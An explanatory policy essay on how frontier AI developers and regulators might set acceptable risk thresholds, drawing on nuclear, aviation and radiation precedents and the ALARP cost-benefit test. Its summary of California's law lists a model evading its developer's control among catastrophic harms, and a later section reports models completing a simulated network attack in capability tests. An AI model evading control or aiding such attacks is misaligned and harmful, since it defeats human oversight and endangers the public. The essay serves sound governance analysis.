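# Setting acceptable risk thresholds for frontier AI without regulatory paralysis

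## What a risk threshold is, and what frontier AI developers are asked to set

A risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on how much estimated risk is acceptable. Regulators in nuclear power, aviation and shipping have used such limits for decades, many of them numerical. Frontier AI usually means the most capable current general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The companies that build these models have promised to set their own limits, and laws in the European Union and several American states now push them to do so. But most of what the companies have written is about which model abilities would trigger extra safeguards. They seldom state how much harm they would accept, or at what probability.

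Even a company that states no risk limit has an implicit one, because developers necessarily accept some risk whenever they start a large training run or release a model, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In their example, releasing a system adds 0.01% to the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon by following its instructions. Whoever approves that release has in effect judged the added risk acceptable, even if nobody estimated it. When the limit is unstated, outsiders cannot check that judgment, and the company can make it afresh each time, after it already knows which answer would let the product ship.

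A limit can be too lax or too strict. A lax limit permits disasters, some of which might be irreversible. The harm from a limit that is too strict, or that regulators keep tightening, is harder to see. Useful products arrive late or never, and people keep using more dangerous ones because the replacements could not meet the limit. Critics have long said this about nuclear regulation. Anyone setting a limit for AI has to consider both errors, and guarding against one tends to make the other more likely.

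### Risk and the words around it

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares two definitions of risk from the international standards bodies. ISO 31000, the general management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the safety standard, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper gives priority to the safety standard for frontier AI, and Koessler and colleagues also treat risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Under this definition, benefits are considered when deciding how much risk to accept, not when estimating the risk, so two technologies with the same estimated risk could reasonably face different limits.

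Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. A model that can help design a pathogen may pose a serious risk if anyone can download it, and a much smaller residual risk if the developer filters requests and vets its users. Most promises about AI concern residual risk, so they depend on how well the safeguards withstand attempts to get around them.

Individual risk is the chance that one particular person comes to harm over some period. Societal risk is about how many people a single event might harm at once. Suppose a hazard gives each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. That could mean scattered accidents that kill about one person a year, or it could mean one catastrophe, expected once in a million years, that kills all of them. The individual risk and the average death toll are the same in both cases, but few people would regard the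 two as equivalent. Regulators who want to capture the difference plot the number of deaths against how often they expect an event at least that deadly, and draw their limit as a line across the chart. Frontier AI policy is mostly about societal risk in this sense. (Koessler and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, for any harm that falls outside the company itself.)

Acceptable risk differs from tolerable risk, though everyday speech tends to blur the two. An acceptable risk is one that people will take without asking anyone to do more about it, while a tolerable risk is one they accept for the sake of a benefit, provided that someone keeps it under control and reduces it where reasonable. Driving is probably a tolerable risk, because people want cars but also want seat belts and roadworthiness tests.

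Together, these two ideas give three zones of risk, an approach many industries use. Above an upper limit, the risk is unacceptable and the activity may not go ahead, whatever its benefits. Below a lower limit, the risk is broadly acceptable and the operator need do nothing more. The tolerable zone is between the two limits. There, the activity may proceed on a condition, most often that the operator has brought the risk as low as is reasonably practicable. Koessler and colleagues mention other possible conditions, such as gathering more information or notifying a regulator. A single limit gives a simpler rule, which allows the activity below the limit and requires the operator to do more before proceeding above it. Much of the argument over risk limits is about how wide the middle zone should be and whether the duty to keep improving inside it ever ends.

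### Three things a threshold can measure

Risk is hard to measure, so people who write rules for AI often set limits on something else. The easiest thing to measure is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A developer can work out this figure before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that better algorithms may allow high-risk systems to fall below the threshold, while large, harmless models exceed it.

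A fixed compute threshold can also cover more models over time without anyone deciding that it should. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for advanced models assumed that the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement that appears with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, and asked the European Commission to update the threshold or find ways around it. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

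A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model that triggers extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's example is a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Testers can check for that more easily than they can estimate deaths, which helps explain why this kind of threshold has become the most common in company policies. But risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. They think this can make thresholds too restrictive. It seems to me that it could also make them too permissive, if there are more willing attackers than the developer assumed.

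A risk threshold limits the harm directly. As Koessler and colleagues formulate it, the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. This is the limit people actually care about, but it is the hardest to apply because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. Koessler and colleagues suggest using it indirectly. A company would first choose its risk threshold, then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then look for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would pass the threshold without safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company uses for everyday decisions. A company that doesn't choose a risk threshold first may, without noticing, tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks, for example, than from biological weapons.

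OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of an expert discussion at the AI Action Summit in Paris, notes that terms such as "risk threshold" and "capability threshold" have no universally accepted definitions. OpenAI, for example, once called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds". The experts in Paris stressed that setting any threshold means deciding how safe is safe enough, which is a value judgment, and that putting the decision in numbers can hide this.

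### What governments and companies have agreed so far

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set risk thresholds, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. Each also agreed to go ahead with a model only if it judged that residual risks would stay below the thresholds and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy the model at all.

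The final paragraph of the commitments lets companies define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which the model operates, or other relevant factors. A company can therefore meet the commitments without ever stating a probability. The commitments are voluntary, and companies may change their approach as long as they explain publicly why.

The EU has gone further. Its AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, offers them a way to comply. Under the Code's safety chapter, in the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a provider must define measurable risk tiers for each main systemic risk. The tiers must be based on capabilities and may also include estimates of risk. At least one tier must lie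 beyond what the model can currently do. The provider must then justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable and include a safety margin in case tests miss some of the model's abilities or users defeat its safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider may not proceed until it has added safeguards and assessed the model again.

Providers must also estimate the probability and severity of each harm. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate", and the Code gives no figure for how much risk is too much. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that providers decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable. They cannot wait until just before a release to decide. This constrains wishful thinking, but a developer can easily comply by setting a lenient limit from the start.

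These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover and the power to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Enforcement began as planned, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments have delayed a different part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, until 2 December 2027 and in some cases August 2028.

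California came next, with Senate Bill 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill the year before, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

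- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition specifies precisely how severe a harm must be to count, but gives little indication of how likely it must be. A "foreseeable and material" risk could have a probability of one in ten or one in ten thousand, so the law leaves open how probable a harm may be before a developer has to stop. The definition also excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form, which requires a comparison with a world without the model.

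Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish and comply with a frontier safety framework. The framework must describe their approach to thresholds for judging whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. They may revise it, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

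New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, she objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed amendments on 27 March 2026, and the amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has almost the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law and the same tests of compute and revenue. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027,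 and the state had opened registration for developers by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. It is uncertain how long the state laws will last, because in June 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

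All of these arrangements leave the developer to choose the level of risk. Koessler and colleagues think regulators would ultimately be the most legitimate people to choose it, which still leaves the matter of how they should. There are five main positions:

- Regulators should fix a numerical limit on the probability of a given harm, and developers should not proceed while their estimated risk is above it.
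- Developers should go on reducing risk until the cost of the next safeguard is grossly disproportionate to the safety it would buy.
- A duty to reduce risk needs a stopping point, because without one the requirements will keep tightening long after the gains have become trivial.
- Regulators should compare a new technology with what people already use, and allow it if it is safer, even if it is still dangerous.
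- Where the harm could be irreversible, developers should have to prove that a system is safe before they go ahead, and any serious doubt should count against them.

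## The case for fixed numerical limits on risk

The simplest of the five positions is to set a maximum probability for a given harm in advance, and to stop developers whose models would exceed it. Koessler and colleagues make the most developed argument for AI, though they hold a milder version. They want companies and regulators to set limits on the likelihood and severity of harm now, but they don't yet trust the risk estimates enough to base release decisions on them alone.

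### What a limit on risk would achieve

Much of the case for fixed numerical limits rests on who bears the harm. When a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage, and the developer suffers little. A limit stated in deaths or dollars applies directly to that damage, while limits on compute or capabilities address it only indirectly.

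A shared unit, such as expected deaths, also lets a company hold cyberattacks and biological attacks to the same standard and divide its safety budget accordingly. Currently, different companies' limits are hard to compare even when they cover the same danger. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that Google DeepMind's 2025 framework defines its cyber threshold by the extra harm it expects, while OpenAI's defines its thresholds by what the model can do, so the same model could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without reaching DeepMind's. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could spend its safety budget consistently by estimating risks, without setting any limit.

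A fixed limit links the risk estimate to a decision. Without one, a company can estimate the risk and then ignore the result, or decide after seeing the figure that it is acceptable. This matters more as models improve. By June 2025, Newman, Raman and colleagues thought that models had started to approach the thresholds companies had set, and that developers would have to learn to refuse a release (*How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, 2025).

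Finally, a limit on risk lets developers choose how to meet it. AI changes quickly, and a regulator who requires a particular safeguard today may be stuck with a poor one in two years. If the regulator sets only the limit, developers have a reason to look for safeguards that are cheaper or work better. But the regulator then has to check each company's risk estimates, and may need to make its own.

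### How other industries chose their numbers

In nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, governments decide how much risk is acceptable and companies have to show that they meet the standard. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report by Behrens and Özcan for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, found that in late 2024 AI developers chose the acceptable level themselves, and governments tested models only if developers let them. Under the EU's rules, developers still choose the level.

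The comparison supports public limits more clearly than numerical ones. Drug regulators in Denmark and Japan weigh each medicine's benefits against its side effects and have no single figure for acceptable harm. Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on thresholds than on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a plant is safe enough.

Probably the best-known numerical risk limit comes from aviation. US guidance from 1988 says that a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. AMC 25.1309, the European regulators' guidance on the equivalent rule, explains the figure. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. That gave a target of one in ten million flight-hours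 for all such faults together. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the target equally among them.

British nuclear regulators set their risk limits by starting from the dangers people already accept in everyday life, such as road accidents. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year.

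The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also set its 1986 safety goals relative to everyday risks, but allowed nuclear power to add only a small fraction to them. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people living near a plant, and the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. For example, if other accidents killed 5 in 10,000 people a year, a reactor could add 5 in 10 million. The NRC also wanted nuclear power to be no more dangerous to society than competing ways of generating electricity, such as coal.

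Nobody can check a death rate that low by counting deaths, so the NRC also sets limits on the events that could lead to them. Behrens and Özcan give these limits as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to the reactor core and 1 in a million for a large release of radioactive material. The NRC uses its safety goals to judge whether plants in general need new safety requirements. Koessler and colleagues note that this is unusual, since most industries compare the estimated risk of each activity directly with the limit. But they recommend a similar approach for AI, in which a limit on harm would help decide which capabilities need which safeguards.

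What any of these limits permits depends on which risks it covers. The US Federal Aviation Administration used to set three separate limits for a rocket launch, each of 30 in a million, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. In 2016 it replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total permitted risk hardly changed, rising from 90 to 100 in a million. But a launch with a risk of 50 in a million from debris and almost none from the other two would have failed under the old limits and would pass under the new one.

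An AI developer that applied a limit of 1 in 10,000 separately to each of ten scenarios could be accepting a total risk of nearly 1 in 1,000. The period over which risk is measured also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies, but point out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, which would put the harm outside the calculation.

Most regulators seem to have copied their figures from other industries or countries. Many use 1 in a million a year for the risk to an individual. Regulators agree much less about single events that kill many people. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an event that kills 1,000 people varied by a factor of 100,000, from 1 in a million a year for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion a year for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

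Some of the variation comes from how strongly regulators want to avoid large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, and 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. Each tenfold increase in deaths cuts the permitted probability a hundredfold. A regulator who cared only about the average number of deaths would cut it tenfold. AI regulators who borrowed a limit from another industry would therefore also adopt that industry's attitude to large accidents.

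### Why the number should not decide alone

Koessler and colleagues raise four objections to their own proposal. They think the most serious is that nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably, because there have been few incidents to learn from.

Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its makers to foresee or answer for them all. Proponents of limits reply that the law already deals with this problem, because causing a harm isn't enough for liability in tort or criminal law. A regulator could similarly restrict the limit to certain harms. For example, it might count an attack carried out with a model's help but not the harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. Limits would be most justified where a single event could do great damage and no other company stood between the developer and the harm.

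A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. A company that wants to release a model can choose favourable assumptions, and the calculation will make the result look more objective than it is. Regulators could check the estimates or require companies to use outside assessors. They could also have different people estimate different stages of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the total.

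The remaining objection is that choosing a limit means deciding how much a life is worth, how much future generations matter and how cautious to be when the facts are unclear. People will disagree about all of these. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make these judgments implicitly, so the difficulty is a reason to start the discussion early. This is a good argument for making the judgment in public but a weaker one for expressing it as a number.

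They advise using risk limits to inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. A company that exceeded a limit might have to run further tests, or tell its board or a regulator, who could have a veto. A company could also keep a capability threshold that looked too lax given its risk estimate, if the capability brought large benefits or the company had good reasons to distrust the estimate. This is probably sensible given how poor the estimates are. But it also gives back much of the discretion that a fixed limit is supposed to remove, because a company that wants to release a model can usually find reasons to distrust an unwelcome estimate.

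### From a limit to a capability threshold

An invented example shows how a limit on harm could become a limit on capabilities. Suppose a regulator decides that the chance of a successful mass-casualty attack must not exceed 1 in 10,000 a year. Analysts think someone attempts such an attack about once every two years, and that each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. Together, these estimates put the risk at 1 in 20,000 a year, which is half the limit. AI could therefore double the success rate before the risk exceeded the limit, provided it didn't also encourage more people to try.

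| Invented case | Attempts a year | Success rate per attempt | Yearly risk of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| AI doubles the success rate | 0.5 | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 (at the limit) |
| AI doubles the number of attempts | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 (at the limit) |
| AI raises both by half | 0.75 | 1.5 in 10,000 | about 1 in 8,900 (over the limit) |

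The developer now has to work out what capabilities would let a model double the success rate. It can't measure this directly, because with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 it would need tens of thousands of trials to see a few successes. But it can divide the attack into stages. Suppose there are five, and the attacker has to complete all of them. The overall success rate is then the product of the five stages' success rates. A model that made each stage 15% more likely to succeed would double the overall rate, since 1.15 to the fifth power is about 2. If the model helped with only one stage, it would have to double that stage's success rate to have the same effect.

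A developer can test these things by giving volunteers harmless tasks that resemble each stage, letting half of them use the model, and comparing the results. To leave a margin for error, it might set its capability threshold at a 10% improvement per stage, which would raise the overall success rate by about 60%. Any model above that threshold would need safeguards.

The same figures show how good the safeguards must be. If a model without safeguards would triple the success rate, it would add a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year to the existing 1 in 20,000. Only half of that added risk fits under the limit, so the safeguards would have to remove at least half of it.

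The result depends heavily on the starting figures. If the success rate without AI were actually 2 in 10,000, AI could not be allowed to add any risk. It is also unclear how developers should divide any added risk that is allowed. For dangers that existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit only the increase that AI causes, but they note that it is unsettled whether a company's baseline should include its competitors' models. If it does, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

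Anterola and colleagues have tried a similar calculation for real cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm from each success. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, add up the results and adjust for how widely the developer releases the model. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

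They compare the added harm with $1 billion, the figure for property damage in California's and New York's laws. On their central assumptions, based on the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a developer would have to reduce effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would allow, which implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. But they chose many of the inputs for illustration, and they compare a yearly total with a figure that the laws apply to a single incident. The 1.5% is therefore more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a target. For biological attacks, they found too little evidence to derive a limit.

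The lowest capability threshold they propose for cyberattacks doesn't depend on these sums. A model would need extra safeguards once it could complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. No model from before 2026 had done this. In tests of two models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues say that this threshold would stand even if their harm figures changed. That makes it easier to defend, but they set it at a visible jump in ability rather than deriving it from a risk limit.

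### How far the supporters agree

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, call on governments and companies to set "good, not perfect" thresholds with generous safety margins, without waiting for better data. One option they give is to require that even the upper end of the confidence interval for a model's added danger stay below the threshold. For models that anyone can download, they suggest a capability threshold perhaps halfway to the level of a human expert. They also recommend setting some thresholds without counting safeguards, because users can often get around them.

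They don't think companies should choose the limits alone. Yet the limits they recommend for weapons and cyberattacks are stated in words. A model crosses the weapons limit, for instance, if it is "substantially more useful" than existing sources to someone planning to use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They sketch numerical limits for other risks but leave the figures as x% and y%. Ziosi and colleagues point to several other proposals. In one of these, a 2025 paper on risk tiers, Caputo and colleagues propose using numerical bands of risk and detailed scenarios to make capability thresholds more robust.

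The best evidence of wider opinion is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). In September and October 2024, the researchers asked experts from government, business, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part, though fewer than 120 answered many of the later questions.

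| Statement (shortened) | Average score |
|---|---|
| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to deploy a model | 1.22 |
| Panels of interested parties should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Risk thresholds should not serve as a strict decision rule | 0.00 |
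| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts clearly wanted some level of risk to be off limits, but they were much less sure that the limit should be a number. About 32% neither agreed nor disagreed that it should, the highest share for any of the 98 statements. They moderately supported basing limits on expert opinion (0.63), other industries' limits (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about basing them on the risks people accept in everyday life, as British nuclear regulators did (−0.02). They worried that companies would play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44) and that reliable ways to estimate risk don't exist (1.23).

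These results probably overstate the support for thresholds in general. Schuett and colleagues never asked whether thresholds were a good way to govern AI, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that they were. Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 paper arguing for risk thresholds. Respondents outside the private sector tended to agree with that paper's main recommendation, that companies should base capability thresholds on risk thresholds, with an average of 0.70, while those in the private sector averaged −0.08.

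## The case for reducing risk until the cost is disproportionate

A fixed limit gives a company no reason to reduce risk further once it has met the limit. Suppose a developer's model poses half the risk that the regulator allows, and a filter costing a few thousand dollars would halve it again. The limit doesn't require the developer to add the filter. Supporters of a continuing duty to reduce risk think the developer should have to, because otherwise it exposes other people to risk that it could remove at almost no cost.

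Supporters of this approach would have companies keep adding safeguards until the next one costs far more than its safety benefit is worth. British regulators call this standard ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Radiation protection uses a similar standard, ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable".

A regulator who sets one limit for all companies has to choose a figure that most can meet, and those that could cheaply do better have no reason to. A continuing duty would also require these companies to reduce their risk further. If the limit turns out to be too lax, the duty will still remove some of the excess risk.

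The duty doesn't replace an upper limit on risk, though. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) points out that a developer may reduce an AI system's risk as far as is technically feasible and still leave a risk that is intolerable given the system's benefits.

### The test from the coal mines

The British test comes from a lawsuit over a mining accident. A section of roadway collapsed and killed a Mr Edwards, and his widow sued the National Coal Board. The Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, according to the Government of Barbados' *Reasonably Practicable*, a guide to safety case law. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every underground roadway. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to do better, as CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal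 Board* (2017) explains.

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith explained what "reasonably practicable" meant. An owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and is excused only if there is "a gross disproportion between them". So an owner need not do everything physically possible, but must still take a measure even if the money, time and trouble somewhat outweigh the benefit. Most of the duties in Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 depend on what is reasonably practicable, and the older cases still influence what that means, according to the textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable*.

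As a formula, the test is:

**Take the measure unless C > D × B**

C is the cost of the measure. B is the money value of the harm it should prevent, calculated by multiplying the fall in the probability of an accident by the number of people the accident would harm and the value of preventing each harm. D is the disproportion factor, which sets how strongly the test favours safety. If D is 1, the test is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Gross disproportion means that D is well above 1, but Asquith gave no figure and British regulators have never agreed on one. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, expects companies to argue for a suitable bias towards safety case by case.

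Definitions of ALARP don't always make this bias clear. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the principle to neural networks and other complex models in safety-critical engineering. It describes ALARP as reducing risk until further reduction becomes "disproportionate to benefits gained". Because this definition omits the word "grossly", a reader could take D to be 1, which would often change the decision.

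The test compares a safeguard's cost with its benefit. The value of the activity itself, such as mining coal, matters only if the safeguard would reduce that value, for example by making a product less useful.

### Why radiation has a duty as well as a limit

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent expert body, bases its recommendations on three principles. Justification means that a decision to expose people to radiation should do more good than harm. Limitation means that nobody's dose should exceed a fixed maximum. Optimisation, the ALARA duty, means that even below that maximum, operators should keep doses and the number of people exposed as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and social factors. The ICRP's original phrase, in 1959, was "as low as practicable".

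Radiation rules include both a dose limit and a duty to reduce doses below it, largely because regulators assume that no dose is free of cancer risk. Some injuries, such as skin damage, occur only above a certain dose, so a limit set safely below that dose prevents them, and further reductions gain nothing. For cancer, regulators use the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero. Under this model, any limit above zero permits some cancers. When the NRC revised its limit for workers, which is 5 rem a year, in 1991, it aimed to make their risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer roughly equal to the risk of death in other industries. It didn't claim that doses below the limit were harmless.

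A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and a millirem is a thousandth of a rem. The average American receives about 620 millirem a year from natural and human-made sources, and a flight across the country adds about 3.5, according to Scientific American. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that each rem adds 5.8 in 10,000 to a person's risk of dying of cancer. On that estimate, the flight adds about 2 in a million, and a year's work at the legal dose limit adds about 3 in 1,000.

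Because the model is linear, regulators can add up small doses across many people. If 1,000 people each receive 10 millirem, their collective dose is 10 person-rem. The model predicts the same number of deaths as if ten people each received 1 rem.

The evidence for the model is good at high doses and weak at low ones. Among survivors of the atomic bombs, cancer risk is proportional to dose down to about 10 rem. Below that, researchers struggle to separate any effect from the cancers people would have had anyway. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, and by the estimate above, a dose of 1 rem would raise that figure by only 0.06 percentage points. Cells can also repair some radiation damage, so the true risk at low doses may be smaller than the model predicts. But the NRC's 2026 proposal to remove ALARA from its rules keeps a linear model, because no alternative has enough scientific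 support. It cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that if a safe dose exists, it is no higher than 1 rem.

### A worked example: the $200,000 filter

To apply the formula to radiation, a regulator needs a dollar value for each person-rem avoided. The current US figure is $7,300 in 2025 dollars, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis*. The NRC gets it by multiplying the cancer risk per rem, 5.8 in 10,000, by its "value of a statistical life", $12.6 million. That value measures what people would pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $126 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $12.6 million to prevent one expected death.

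In 1975 the NRC found published estimates from $10 to $980 and no consensus among them, so it set the value at $1,000 as an interim measure. It raised the value to $2,000 in 1995, and a 2022 report raised it to $5,200 in 2014 dollars.

Suppose a nuclear plant could install a filter that costs $200,000 over its lifetime and spares 50 workers 20 millirem a year each for ten years. The filter would avoid a total dose of 10 person-rem. At $7,300 per person-rem, that is worth $73,000, ignoring any discount for benefits in later years. The table shows the most the plant would have to spend on the filter under the NRC's best estimate of the value of a person-rem and under the low and high values it uses to test its results.

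| Value per person-rem | Maximum required spending, factor of 1 | Maximum required spending, factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $4,300 (low) | $43,000 | $430,000 |
| $7,300 (best estimate) | $73,000 | $730,000 |
| $10,700 (high) | $107,000 | $1,070,000 |

Raising the factor from 1 to 10 means the plant has to install the filter at all three values of a person-rem instead of at none of them. The choice of factor therefore matters more here than the uncertainty about what a person-rem is worth. The decision changes at a factor of about 2.7.

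The filter would prevent about 0.006 expected deaths, at a cost of roughly $34 million per death. With a factor of 10, the plant would have to keep buying safeguards until they cost $126 million per expected death, which is hard to defend if the same money could save many more lives elsewhere. But there are reasons to choose a factor somewhat above 1. The plant keeps the money it saves by omitting the filter, while its workers bear the risk. The NRC's figure also covers only cancer deaths, not the harm to people who get cancer and survive.

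Even with a high factor, the duty to reduce risk ends at some point. Suppose the filter removes about 90% of the dose, and the plant could add a second one behind it for another $200,000. The second filter would remove 90% of the remaining dose, or about 1 person-rem. With a factor of 10, the plant would have to spend no more than $73,000 to avoid that dose, so it could stop at one filter. But it has to assess each filter separately. Together, the two filters would cost $400,000 and avoid 11 person-rem, worth $803,000 after applying the factor, so they would pass the test as a package even though the second filter fails it.

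American operators often behave as though the factor were above 1, although the US rule doesn't specify one. The NRC reports that operators differ widely in what they will spend to avoid a given dose, and that they generally spend well above the NRC's official value. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the planned guidance for the rule that would replace ALARA would still compare the cost of a safeguard with the value of the person-rem avoided.

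### Keeping ALARA but showing the calculation

Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Don't scrap ALARA—modernize it*, argue that regulators should keep the duty and tie it to explicit cost-benefit analysis. They accept that the balancing implied by "reasonably achievable" has weakened over time, and they report other observers' view that practice has drifted towards "as low as possible". Operators have often relied on qualitative judgment, and the NRC's records don't always show how anyone weighed the dose saved against the cost.

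They propose that the regulator first use cost-benefit analysis to identify the measures whose benefits justify their costs, then choose the one that leaves the lowest exposure. In their example, one technology reduces dose by 1 millirem and another by 2. If both are worth their cost, they say, efficiency alone doesn't determine which to choose, and ALARA favours the larger reduction.

The proposal can favor the more protective of two technologies even when the extra protection costs more than it is worth. Suppose each would protect 1,000 workers. The first costs $1,000 and saves each worker 1 millirem, avoiding 1 person-rem in total, worth $7,300. The second costs $14,000 and saves each worker 2 millirem, avoiding 2 person-rem, worth $14,600. Both pass the cost-benefit test, so the proposal would select the second. But the extra millirem per worker costs $13,000 and is worth only $7,300,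 so an economist who wanted the largest net benefit would choose the first.

In this case, the preference for lower exposure works like a disproportion factor of almost 2 on the last step. The extra cost may be reasonable for the sake of caution, and the proposal limits it, because the total cost of the chosen measure can never exceed its total benefit, as it could under a gross disproportion test. The modernised version of ALARA would therefore be less demanding than ALARP, but more demanding than a rule that maximises net benefit.

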